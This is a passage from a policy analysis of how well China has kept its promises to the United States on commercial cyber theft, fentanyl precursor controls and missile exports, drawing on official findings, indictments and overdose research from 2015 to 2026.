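The hackers may also have shifted to targets in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites figures from the Russian security company Kaspersky showing that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. One group in FireEye's study stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, though it kept compromising American servers, probably to use them for attacks on others. This behaviour is more consistent with fear of American penalties, or with a new focus on military targets, than with a loss of interest in foreign secrets.

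FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups. Some stopped, some changed their tools after a report exposed them, and one kept stealing from chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same methods from mid-2014 to June 2016. A single order from Beijing, whether it followed the indictments or the agreement, should have produced a more uniform change. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's campaign together made careless theft by army units too risky, and the agreement then helped keep the level of theft low for a year or two.

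### How the promise broke down

American officials were cautious from the start. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in February 2016 that there had been some reduction but "the jury's out" (Washington Times, 2016). Admiral Michael Rogers, the head of the NSA, said in April that Chinese hackers were still entering American networks and that it was unclear whether they were doing so for commercial gain.

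FireEye's cases from those months show the difficulty. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group entered an American technology company and collected files on navigation software, apparently to remove them. In April and May 2016, three groups entered four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, but FireEye did not see them take any data. These look like targets that would interest Chinese industry, but they would also interest the Chinese army.

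By 2018 the official tone had changed. Rogers told the Senate that hackers based in China had kept stealing business secrets, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China Violated Obama-Xi Agreement to Halt Cyber Theft*. In July, American intelligence agencies reported that the theft was continuing, but "at lower volumes" than before 2015, according to a news story reproduced in Asymmetric Dialogue's *Chinese theft continues in cyberspace as new threats emerge* (2018). In November, when asked whether China was violating the agreement, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said, "We think they are," but added that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015.

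The US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, went further. In a March 2018 report, the office accused China of supporting intrusions into American commercial networks, and its *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018), published on 20 November, found that China had not fundamentally changed its conduct. Both reports deserve some caution because the administration was using them to justify tariffs. Joyce's statement is probably better evidence because he volunteered a fact that helped China's case.

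ASPI made the most useful comparison, because it looked at China's promises to three countries. Working with researchers in the United States and Germany, it found that China was not honouring its commitments. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, summarises the finding as a clear or likely breach in each country and says that the spying had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Australia is a useful case because its promise, made in April 2017, had the same kind of wording as the American one, but Australia had never threatened sanctions on a comparable scale. *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets* (2018) describes an Australian media investigation which found that Chinese attacks on the country's companies increased sharply the following year.

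The clause bound the whole government, so it still applied after the move to the Ministry of State Security. But the move made breaches harder to detect, because the ministry's hackers were more skilled than the army's and relied heavily on contractors. Officers also kept using methods the clause did not cover. In October 2018, Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, a ministry officer, to the United States for trying to get secrets about jet-engine fan blades from a GE Aviation engineer. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

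The most detailed public accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of a hacking group known as APT10. Prosecutors said they worked for a Chinese company and acted in association with the ministry's Tianjin bureau. The group allegedly stole business and technical secrets from more than 45 companies and agencies in the United States, in industries from aviation to pharmaceuticals. It was also accused of breaking into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems, and through them reaching clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated China's commitment.

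The hacking alleged against Zhu and Zhang ran from 2006 to 2018, through the years when China seemed to be complying. When hackers break into one service provider and use that access to steal data from dozens of its clients, analysts may count only one intrusion. The number of intrusions could therefore fall sharply without an equal fall in the amount stolen. Zhu and Zhang have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

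### The dialogue, the hotline and the trade war

The 2015 agreement also set up ways to handle complaints. Each side would respond promptly when the other asked for help dealing with malicious hacking. Ministers would meet twice a year to review those responses, and a hotline would let officials escalate stalled requests. A separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for state conduct.

The two governments kept these promises for about a year. They held the first ministerial meeting in December 2015, before the deadline, and two more in 2016. When the US Homeland Security secretary pulled out of the June 2016 meeting because of a mass shooting in Orlando, China still sent senior leaders. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the US delegation instead, said her side told the Chinese in every conversation that it was watching.

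In April 2017 Donald Trump and Xi replaced the meetings with a broader Law Enforcement and Cyber Security Dialogue, which ChinaFile's *Cyber Norms in U.S.-China Relations* (2017) expected to take over the discussion. The dialogue met that October, and there is no public sign of a second session. There also seems to be no public record of either side using the hotline to resolve a dispute. The meetings lapsed before American officials began accusing China of a breach, so the officials had no regular forum in which to press the accusation.

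Some experts feared that the trade war would end the agreement. In July 2018, as the first large American tariffs took effect, Lewis said that most people thought the deal was holding but that the dispute could cause it to collapse (Mitchell, 2018, in *CSIS' Lewis*). The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) argued that loud accusations might backfire, because China could resume hacking if it felt cheated.

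The trade war cannot have started the breach, because security researchers had publicly exposed APT10's campaign against service providers in April 2017, more than a year before the tariffs. But the trade war probably removed a reason to stop. Xi could avoid sanctions in 2015 by making a promise, whereas by late 2018 US tariffs already covered about $250 billion of Chinese exports. Washington had imposed them over a long list of complaints, so China could not expect it to lift them if only the hacking ended.

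### China's denials and the American half

China has denied the accusations throughout. In 2013 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called Mandiant's findings "irresponsible and unprofessional". After Joyce's statement in 2018, the ministry said American accusations "lack factual basis" and urged Washington to cooperate. Knake had predicted that China would deny the accusations whether or not they were true, so the denials are weak evidence either way.

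China's complaints about American spying have more substance. After the 2014 indictments, the state-run *Global Times* said Snowden's documents had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance". The documents included evidence that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms-equipment maker. American officials said the agency spied for national security and did not pass secrets to American companies. Washington would probably not have accepted the same explanation from Beijing if Chinese hackers had broken into the servers of Cisco, Huawei's American rival.

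The Huawei operation came before the agreement, and there is no public evidence that the United States has broken the clause since. But keeping the promise required little change from Washington. Obama said the United States already did not hack for commercial gain, and it has few state-owned companies to receive stolen secrets. The clause still allowed the kind of spying at which the United States excelled, while banning a practice that China found useful.

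Xi has continued to press the point. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that when Trump raised hacking in Beijing in May 2026, Xi responded by bringing up American attacks on China. Trump told reporters afterwards, "what they do, we do too". He did not mention commercial theft, but his remark blurred the distinction between it and other spying, which Obama had persuaded Xi to accept.

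### How the agreement looks in 2025 and 2026

American officials and researchers now mostly write about Chinese hacking as if the agreement no longer existed. Shedd (2026), a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June that China's campaign of industrial espionage "has not stopped" (*Statement for the Record*). Shedd proposed seven remedies without mentioning the 2015 agreement. Other witnesses at the hearing, which also covered the theft of AI technology, warned that broad suspicion of Chinese students and researchers would harm American security (Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

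Commercial theft is also no longer the main worry. In *Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Hearing 3/5/2025*, Joyce (2025) says Chinese state hackers have moved from stealing intellectual property to preparing destructive attacks on American infrastructure. The best-known campaign of that kind is Volt Typhoon. A separate campaign, Salt Typhoon, penetrated American telephone companies and may have exposed the data of nearly every American. Neither is evidence of a breach of the 2015 agreement, because its clause on commercial theft did not cover sabotage or spying on communications.

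The record on commercial espionage is less clear. The security company CrowdStrike reported a 150 percent rise in Chinese espionage attacks in a single year and a 300 percent rise in targeted attacks on industry, figures cited at the April 2026 hearing. These figures suggest that the decline of 2014–16 is over, but they do not show how much of the new activity is meant to help Chinese companies.

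*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) proposes that Washington treat the mere presence of Chinese hackers in a water plant or power grid as a violation, whatever they meant to do there. Investigators would need to prove only presence, which they can establish from the victim's own network. A similar rule for company secrets would be much harder to agree on, because it would also restrict the American spying that the 2015 clause allowed.

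### Was it kept, observed and enforced?

China partly kept the promise for a limited time. Its hackers stole much less from American companies in 2016 than in 2013, though most of the decline came before the promise. China was breaking the promise by 2018 at the latest. If the APT10 charges are true, China probably never kept it in the strict sense that no agency committed or knowingly supported any commercial theft. The United States appears to have kept its side, and gave up almost nothing to do so.

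The United States could only partly observe whether China was keeping its promise. American companies and agencies could see many of the break-ins and often identify the group responsible, but they could seldom show what the stolen data was for, which determined whether a theft broke the promise. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) concluded that this ambiguity had created a grey zone. American officials took more than two years to move from "the jury's out" to a public accusation, even though they were watching an activity that happened many times a year.

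US pressure worked better before the agreement than after it. The indictments and the threat of sanctions, with a summit as the deadline, certainly helped produce the agreement and probably helped change China's conduct. After China broke the agreement, the United States charged more hackers and imposed tariffs, but neither restored compliance. It could not arrest most of the hackers, and China could not get the tariffs removed by ending the theft.

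The threat of sanctions has also become less believable. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon because officials feared jeopardizing a trade deal. Although Salt Typhoon was a different kind of hacking from the commercial espionage covered by the 2015 agreement, the pause suggests that Beijing can now avoid penalties for hacking because it has something Washington wants more. This was much less true in September 2015.

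## Pledges on fentanyl and its precursor chemicals

Since 2018 China has repeatedly promised the United States that it would restrict fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anaesthetic. It is so potent that traffickers can supply a large market with a small volume, and a slight error in the dose can kill. American overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl and its relatives, peaked at 77,695 in the year to June 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

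The fentanyl pledges depend on private companies, as many AI pledges would, while the 2015 hacking agreement mainly covered state agencies and their contractors. Beijing can publish a new rule in a day, but it has to get thousands of chemical makers, brokers and shippers to obey it.

### From Chinese chemical makers to Mexican laboratories

The fentanyl trade begins with companies that make precursor chemicals, the ingredients of the drug. Many of these chemicals also go into medicines, pesticides or plastics. In *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Liu (2026) explains that the suppliers can work like any other exporter. They and their brokers have websites, product lists and sales staff who answer messages. They ship the chemicals to Mexico, sometimes through the United States, and American prosecutors allege that some suppliers or brokers falsify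 labels and customs forms.

The Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels make the fentanyl in hidden laboratories in Mexico, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025). They press much of it into fake medicines, often with pill presses from China, and smuggle it into the United States.

The payments to Chinese suppliers can be small. The US Treasury alleged that one Mexican bank, CIBanco, processed just over $2.1 million in payments to Chinese companies that shipped precursors between 2021 and 2024. Officials have to find these modest orders among China's enormous chemical exports. The State Department says it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drugs to the United States, so the dispute is mostly about how hard Beijing tries to stop the sellers.

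The main tool for controlling fentanyl-type drugs is scheduling, or placing a substance on a legal list that makes unlicensed production or sale an offence. A government can schedule a whole family of drugs at once by describing the chemical structure they share. This works well for fentanyl-type drugs because few have any lawful use. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, knows of 183 with no lawful use.

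Precursors have lawful buyers, so governments usually list them one at a time, which encourages traffickers to substitute unlisted chemicals. They can switch to a close relative of the listed precursor or start from a chemical used at an earlier stage of production. UN member states put two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and two more in 2024.

### The 2019 ban on fentanyl-type drugs

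Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, during the first US-China trade war. The White House announced afterwards that Xi had agreed to make fentanyl a controlled substance. On 1 April 2019 Chinese authorities made all fentanyl-related substances controlled as a class, and the rule took effect on 1 May.

Direct shipments then almost stopped, a clearer result than most promises between the two governments have produced. In 2016 and 2017, 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States came from China. In March 2025, the State Department reported that American authorities had detected almost none arriving directly from China since the ban.

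But traffickers adapted by moving production to Mexico, which replaced China as the main source from about 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico's Role*, 2025). Chinese companies sold the ingredients instead of the drug. Annual deaths involving synthetic opioids peaked at more than double the 2019 figure. The move to Mexico was only one reason for the increase. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) cites an estimate that the pandemic and its restrictions could account for up to 49 percent of the increase in all overdose deaths in 2020.

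In August 2019 Trump complained that Xi had promised to stop the sale of fentanyl to the United States and that this had never happened. China scheduled the drug within five months of the promise but did not end its part in the supply, so whether it kept the promise depends on what Xi agreed to. The White House's announcement supports the narrower reading, that he agreed only to schedule the drug.

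### Cooperation stops and restarts

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by suspending several kinds of cooperation with Washington, including counternarcotics work and some military talks. The 2019 ban stayed in force, but for fifteen months American investigators had little official help from China in pursuing Chinese suppliers.

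China was also slow to schedule new precursors. It waited until September 2024 to list the three that the UN had voted to control in 2022, about two and a half years earlier. The suspension probably explains part of the delay but doesn't excuse it, because a UN convention requires China to control these chemicals regardless of its relations with Washington.

Xi and Joe Biden agreed to resume the work when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its trade blacklist. Beijing had called the listing an obstacle to cooperation. China's narcotics commission warned companies about selling chemicals that could end up in drugs. A joint working group met in Beijing on 30 January 2024, and by China's count the two sides exchanged information more than a hundred times over roughly the next year.

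The September 2024 order covered seven substances, three of them fentanyl precursors and the rest mostly ingredients of other synthetic drugs. In July 2025 China added 4-piperidone and a closely related chemical, which traffickers can use at an earlier stage of production. With that addition, China regulated all seven fentanyl precursors that are under international control.

### What the tariffs achieved

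Trump returned to office in January 2025 and turned fentanyl into a trade dispute. In February he put an extra 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, saying Beijing had failed to stop the suppliers, and in March he doubled it. The tariff was later reduced and then removed, all within about a year, which makes it an unusually good test of enforcement.

| Date | State of the fentanyl tariff | What China did |
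|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | Imposed at 10 percent, then raised to 20 | Imposed tariffs in return and published a white paper rejecting blame |
| June–July 2025 | 20 percent | Scheduled two more precursors |
| November 2025 | Cut to 10 percent | Required export licences for 13 chemicals bound for North America |
| February 2026 | Struck down by the Supreme Court | Held a drug-intelligence meeting with American officials |
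| May 2026 | None | Added three chemicals to the licence list |
| September 2026 | None | Added two more and issued new guidelines for prosecuting fentanyl cases |

While the tariff was rising, China offered little that it had not already planned. In its March 2025 white paper, China said it was working on scheduling the two piperidones, which the UN had listed a year earlier. Chinese officials also said the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to anti-drug cooperation.

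China tightened its controls further once it could get something in return. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and reached a wider trade deal. On 10 November the United States halved the fentanyl tariff, and on the same day China added the United States, Mexico and Canada to the list of countries for which exporters of certain precursors need a special licence. Global Sanctions' *China adds US, Mexico & Canada adds precursor chemicals to export control* (2025) notes that the list previously contained only Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan.

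The new rule was narrower than the promise the White House had reported. The White House said China had agreed to "stop the shipment" of certain chemicals to North America and to strictly control exports of others to every country in the world. The Chinese notice required licences for the 13 chemicals but did not ban them. It applied only to exports to the three North American countries, according to WorldECR's *China enacts restrictions on precursor chemicals to US following Trump-Xi deal* (2025), so a broker could try to send a shipment to Guatemala without a licence and then on to Mexico by land. China could still keep the first part of the reported promise by refusing every licence for the designated chemicals, but the public record does not show how many it has refused.

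Another promise from that month is impossible to judge. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said China had agreed to a plan to stop fentanyl-related chemicals, but Liu points out that neither side has published how the plan would work, its timetable or any measure of success.

Two American courts had ruled against the tariff well before Busan, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ended it by striking down all the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. China kept expanding its controls after that, which suggests that the fentanyl tariff was not the main reason for its new rules. It added three chemicals in May, a week after Trump's visit to Beijing, as reported in The Standard's *China adds chemicals to narcotics precursor list after Trump visit* (2026). It added another two, bringing the total to 18, days before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Fortune's *China tightens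 controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026).

Summits therefore predict China's announcements better than the tariff level does. Economic pressure may still have had an effect, because China had a broader tariff truce to protect in 2026 and Trump had other legal ways to tax its exports. Liu thinks Trump's pressure may have sped up the changes to the lists, but she finds no public evidence that it disrupted the trade for long.

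A general tariff also costs a Chinese furniture maker far more than it costs a broker who sells a few drums of precursor to Mexico. The broker has little reason to stop unless Chinese police make him, so the tariff can work only by persuading Beijing to enforce the law against brokers.

### Policing the sellers

The Chinese embassy in Washington says that between October 2023 and August 2025 the government shut down 286 companies, made more than 500 others delete information about chemical sales, and removed about 160,000 advertisements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reports these figures, along with about 300 arrests after the San Francisco summit. Nobody outside China knows how many companies sell to traffickers or how many of the 286 reopened under new names, so the closures could have affected most of the trade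 or a small part of it.

Sellers inside China told the newspaper that officials now watch listed chemicals and online advertising more closely, but that enforcement varies widely from place to place. An employee of a chemical maker in Hubei province said some companies had left the business after 2023. The employee's own company sold fewer controlled chemicals than before but still had buyers, including some in Mexico, and the employee said "it's not much trouble to do that". One anonymous seller's account is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the State Department's description of Chinese enforcement in 2025 as "uneven and opaque".

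The department also complained that China had often failed to act against companies selling precursors not yet listed. A recent case partly counters this complaint. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that American officials passed on information about two Chinese nationals in May 2026, and that Chinese police arrested 21 people and seized unlisted precursors in August. Chinese police can evidently act against such sellers when they choose to. But they were already investigating the group, and the chemicals were for synthetic cannabinoids, not fentanyl.

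Prosecution can take much longer. Xinhua's *China firmly committed to global drug-control cooperation* (2026) reports that a Chinese court sentenced a father and son to six years and five and a half years in prison for organising illegal sales of controlled stimulants. The case began with an American tip in June 2023, and Xinhua reported the sentences in August 2026. Between those dates, Chinese ministries changed the precursor lists four times.

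In April 2024 the House committee on competition with China reported that Beijing was refunding value-added tax to companies that exported fentanyl-type drugs and precursors, including substances that were illegal under China's own laws. Many countries refund this tax on exports, and Chinese officials may have been using a long product list that nobody had checked against the narcotics list. Even so, if the committee is right, one part of the government was rewarding exports that another part had banned.

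Beijing replies that American demand for drugs is the root of the crisis and that Washington is shifting the blame. Liu largely accepts the point about demand. She says China did not create the crisis, and lists the overprescription of painkillers, gaps in treatment and the Mexican cartels among its causes. But American demand has no bearing on whether China policed its exporters as it had promised, or on whether it paid them tax refunds.

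### Did China's controls save American lives?

Falling deaths would be the best sign that the pledges had worked. Deaths involving synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024 and a provisional 37,393 in 2025. Overdose deaths from all drugs totaled nearly 68,000 in the year to March 2026, about 9,500 fewer than in the previous year (Jennings 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

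In January 2026 the journal *Science* published an article by Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and four colleagues, who argued that a shortage of fentanyl was an important cause. They called it a supply shock, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". They had no direct measure of how much precursor reached Mexico, so they combined several indirect ones:

- The average purity of the fentanyl powder that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tested fell from about 25 percent in 2023 to 11 percent at the end of 2024.
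- Police and border officers seized less fentanyl.
- Users of the online forum Reddit mentioned shortages much more often in mid-2023, at about the time deaths began to fall.
- Deaths also fell in Canada, where criminal groups buy precursors from China too but the government treats drug use very differently.

The Canadian comparison is the most persuasive of these, because it makes a purely American explanation less likely. However, Driscoll (2026), in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, reports that the researchers still consider treatment and prevention essential, and that past limits on precursors often had only short-lived effects.

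Other American evidence supports the same conclusion. The DEA seized 29 percent less fentanyl in 2024 than in 2023 and said that many producers in Mexico were struggling to get key precursors, according to Columbia Gorge News. ABC7 News' *Disruption to the fentanyl supply chain is working* reports that the share of tested pills with a potentially lethal dose fell from 76 percent to 29 percent in two years. The DEA has also found that some Chinese suppliers are wary of foreign customers.

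Deaths started to fall in mid-2023, when China had suspended cooperation and the San Francisco summit was still months away, so it is hard to credit the promises for the decline. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the article, suggests that Chinese authorities may have begun their crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug-policy scholar at Brookings, doubts this because relations were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted to publicize any such help.

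*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) tested the purity argument region by region. If purity drives deaths, the two should rise and fall together. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's national purity figure doubled, from 12.8 to 25.8 percent. Yet fentanyl deaths fell by 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South, and rose only in the West, by 9 percent. Over the following year, purity fell by more than half, and deaths fell by 44 to 49 percent in all four regions.

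Dasgupta and colleagues also checked how easily a similar pattern could arise by chance. The *Science* article had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, where 1 is a perfect match. They found a correlation of 0.63 between deaths and American inflation, which has no plausible direct effect on overdoses. Many things rose during the pandemic and fell after it, so two of them can easily move together without either causing the other.

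This seriously weakens the purity evidence, but it does not rule out a shortage. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on testing large seizures, which tend to be purer. That may have exaggerated the peak in purity, as Dasgupta and colleagues say, but it could also have exaggerated the earlier rise on which their main test depends. The data are probably too poor to establish whether there was a shortage.

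Overdose deaths may have fallen for many other reasons. Health workers gave out more naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, and more people received treatment. Fewer people were starting to use opioids, and some users took smaller amounts or stopped injecting. Dealers mixed fentanyl with sedatives that many users disliked. The modelling study *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* lists fentanyl "saturation" among the main causes, meaning that the drug had few new local markets left to enter.

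The geography of the decline in deaths fits the saturation explanation fairly well. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* found that the decline seemed to begin on the East Coast and move west, much as fentanyl had. A sudden shortage of Chinese chemicals should have affected the whole country at about the same time. The study also estimated that fentanyl's shrinking share of seized drugs was associated with only about 9 percent of the fall in deaths. However, that share is a crude measure of supply because it doesn't account for purity.

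The latest figures from the western states should also lower confidence in the controls. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, used urine tests from patients in addiction treatment. In the West, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 percent over the next two years, to about 50 percent above their starting level. In the other three regions, they ended between 34 and 65 percent below their starting levels.

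The rebound in the West came while China was adding chemicals to its lists. The immediate cause may be that western dealers switched from fake pills to powder, which is usually stronger. But producers could hardly have kept supplying a stronger product if they were very short of ingredients. They may have found unlisted substitutes or other suppliers, and American intelligence agencies now name India alongside China as a main source of precursors.

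Chinese controls probably made fentanyl scarcer for a time, most plausibly in 2024, and so prevented some deaths. They are much less likely to have started the decline in deaths, and nobody yet knows how many lives they saved.

### A verdict on the pledges

China has a good record of passing the rules it promised, usually within weeks or months. It kept the 2019 promise as written, but traffickers defeated its purpose. Its November 2025 rule covered only part of what the White House said Xi had agreed to. China has partly kept its promises to act against sellers. It has made arrests and closures, but enforcement varies widely between localities. It has been least dependable on cooperation, which it suspended for fifteen months over a dispute unrelated to drugs.

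Anyone can read a new Chinese rule once it is published, but enforcement is much harder to observe because outsiders depend on the cases and totals that Chinese officials choose to release. Liu suggests that Congress ask for data on refused licences, customs seizures, prosecutions and company closures, which would measure China's effort more directly than American deaths do. The United States also reduced its own ability to observe enforcement in 2024, when the DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou, reportedly to save resources, and kept those in Beijing and Hong Kong.

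American pressure and summits helped produce new rules, but there is little sign that they produced steady enforcement, and China showed in 2022 that it could use cooperation on drugs as leverage of its own. Penalties aimed at particular sellers would fit the problem better than tariffs. A bill that House members reintroduced in August 2026 would extend sanctions to Chinese companies, ships and ports that help the trade, according to News On AIR's *US lawmakers tighten China-linked fentanyl networks by reintroducing bill* (2026). American indictments alone rarely reach people in China. The exception was the case against Hubei Aoks, a chemical company that the Justice Department charged in November 2024 along with several of its employees. China's police ministry told the department that it had made its own arrests and dissolved the company.

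## Promises not to export missile and nuclear technology

American officials have sought Chinese promises on missile and nuclear exports since the 1980s, long before the two governments bargained over hacking or fentanyl. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls China's record on arms control commitments "poor". The export promises are an obvious test of that claim because they are the closest the two countries have come to arms control.

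China's record before it made these promises was poor. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) cites a 1983 American intelligence estimate that Beijing had been exporting nuclear materials without international inspection since 1981, mainly to earn foreign currency. Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015) reports that A. Q. Khan, who once ran Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, said that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, so this help did not violate it.

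### The missile and nuclear rules

In 1987 a group of industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement to limit missile exports. Its strictest rules cover Category I, which consists of complete missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, their main subsystems, and the factories that make them. Category II covers parts and materials, many of which also have civilian uses. Each of the 35 members applies the rules through its own laws, and there are no inspections to check compliance. China has promised to respect the guidelines but has never been a member. It applied in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

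The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides outside inspection of nuclear exports, checking that nobody diverts material from civilian sites to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. A country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty can accept safeguards at one reactor and refuse them elsewhere. Pakistan does this, so its weapons programme can use sites that inspectors never visit.

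### The M-11 missiles

In 1991 the United States determined that China had supplied Pakistan with parts for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile, and imposed sanctions. China tentatively promised in November 1991 and February 1992 to abide by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and Washington lifted the sanctions.

According to *Testimony* (1998) by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons exports, China then exported complete missiles to Pakistan in the autumn of 1992. The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993, but only for the export of missile parts. The Wisconsin Project lists ten Chinese organizations sanctioned in 1993–94, including the aerospace ministry itself, so Beijing could hardly blame traders acting without its approval.

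The distinction between missiles and parts mattered commercially. Under American law, a company that sold a complete missile could lose access to a wide range of American goods, including satellites, for at least two years. A company that sold parts lost access only to missile equipment and technology. According to the Wisconsin Project's testimony, China switched to exporting missiles piecemeal after 1992. This substitution carried lighter penalties under American law.

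The United States lifted the 1993 sanctions after 14 months, when China agreed to stop selling missile technology to Pakistan, as Cornwell reported in the *Independent*. In the joint statement of October 1994, China accepted that a missile's "inherent" capability determined whether the rules covered it, which an analysis from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies found was the only major change from the earlier deal. Sellers could no longer rely on the advertised range, because a missile that falls just short of 300 kilometres with a heavy warhead may fly further with a lighter one. American officials hailed the statement as a promise not to sell the M-11, but Chinese officials never conceded that the rules covered that missile.

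The United States did not formally determine until November 2000, eight years after the reported shipment, that Chinese organisations had sent Pakistan complete M-11 missiles. As late as 1996, the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported that no administration had found that China had sold complete missiles since its 1987 sale to Saudi Arabia.

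Poor intelligence and the prospect of sanctions both contributed to the delay. A formal finding required the president to impose the heavier sanctions or publicly waive them. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said officials had insisted on strong evidence partly because sanctions had serious diplomatic and economic consequences (Disarmament Diplomacy, *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements*, 2000). A heavy automatic penalty can evidently make a government reluctant to declare a breach it already suspects.

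### The November 2000 pledge

On 21 November 2000 China's Foreign Ministry said it had "no intention to assist, in any way" any country in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined by the range and payload limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It also promised to publish a list of missile-related goods that exporters could sell only with a licence. The promised list addressed an ambiguity in China's earlier promises, because American officials had given conflicting accounts of whether those covered the MTCR's list of controlled items or only its general guidelines.

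*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that Washington announced its side of the bargain less than an hour later. It waived sanctions for past Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing licences for American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets. It penalized the Pakistani and Iranian buyers, but they were already under so many restrictions that this had little economic effect. When asked why China did not simply join the MTCR, a Chinese embassy spokesman said there was no "rush" and pointed out that other countries had written the rules without China.

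Boucher said there would be no "leakage" if China applied the new rules. But in the first months of 2001, a Chinese company reportedly delivered missile components to Pakistan 12 times. On 1 September, the State Department sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and again blocked satellite exports to China.

The two governments then had to deal with contracts that Chinese companies had signed before the pledge. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Continue Missile Proliferation Talks* reports that Washington wanted its concerns about these contracts settled before lifting the sanctions. China's statement made no exception for old contracts, and a promise not to help "in any way" would seem to cover them.

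China published its export regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, 21 months after promising to do so "at an early date" and two months before its president, Jiang Zemin, was due to meet George W. Bush. By then the sanctions were expensive for China, which had launched no commercial satellites since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003). The loss of that business and the approaching summit probably hastened the regulations, but the regulations did not end the exports. American intelligence reported that Chinese organisations were still helping Pakistan towards serial production of short-range missiles in the second half of 2003.

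### When the American findings stopped

In its annual review of arms control commitments, the U.S. State Department (2023) found that China had "failed to adhere" to the 2000 pledge because organisations based there kept supplying controlled goods to foreign missile programmes. American diplomats raised a number of cases with Beijing during 2022, and most remained unresolved. The United States also imposed missile sanctions on three large Chinese defence organisations that year.

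The department then announced that it would stop reporting on the pledge in this review, and gave its reasons only in a classified annex. The next two editions contain no finding on Chinese missile exports. The more recent one, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), still raises concerns about Chinese biological research, so the department had not stopped criticising China altogether.

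The department's other reports suggest that China has not begun to keep its promise, though the latest edition alone might give that impression. According to the Congressional Research Service, those reports say Chinese firms and individuals worked to supply weapons programmes in North Korea, Iran and Pakistan in 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 the department described organisations in China as Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment and technology.

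In its 2000 statement, China promised to require licences from "all Chinese entities and individuals", so enforcement was part of the commitment. Beijing could still argue that it didn't promise to stop companies' exports, because the statement's first sentence, read narrowly, covers only what the state itself would do. Vann Van Diepen, a former American official, said in 2017 that China had not put enough effort into stopping the sales, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". The same could be said of China's uneven policing of fentanyl suppliers, though that problem is more recent.

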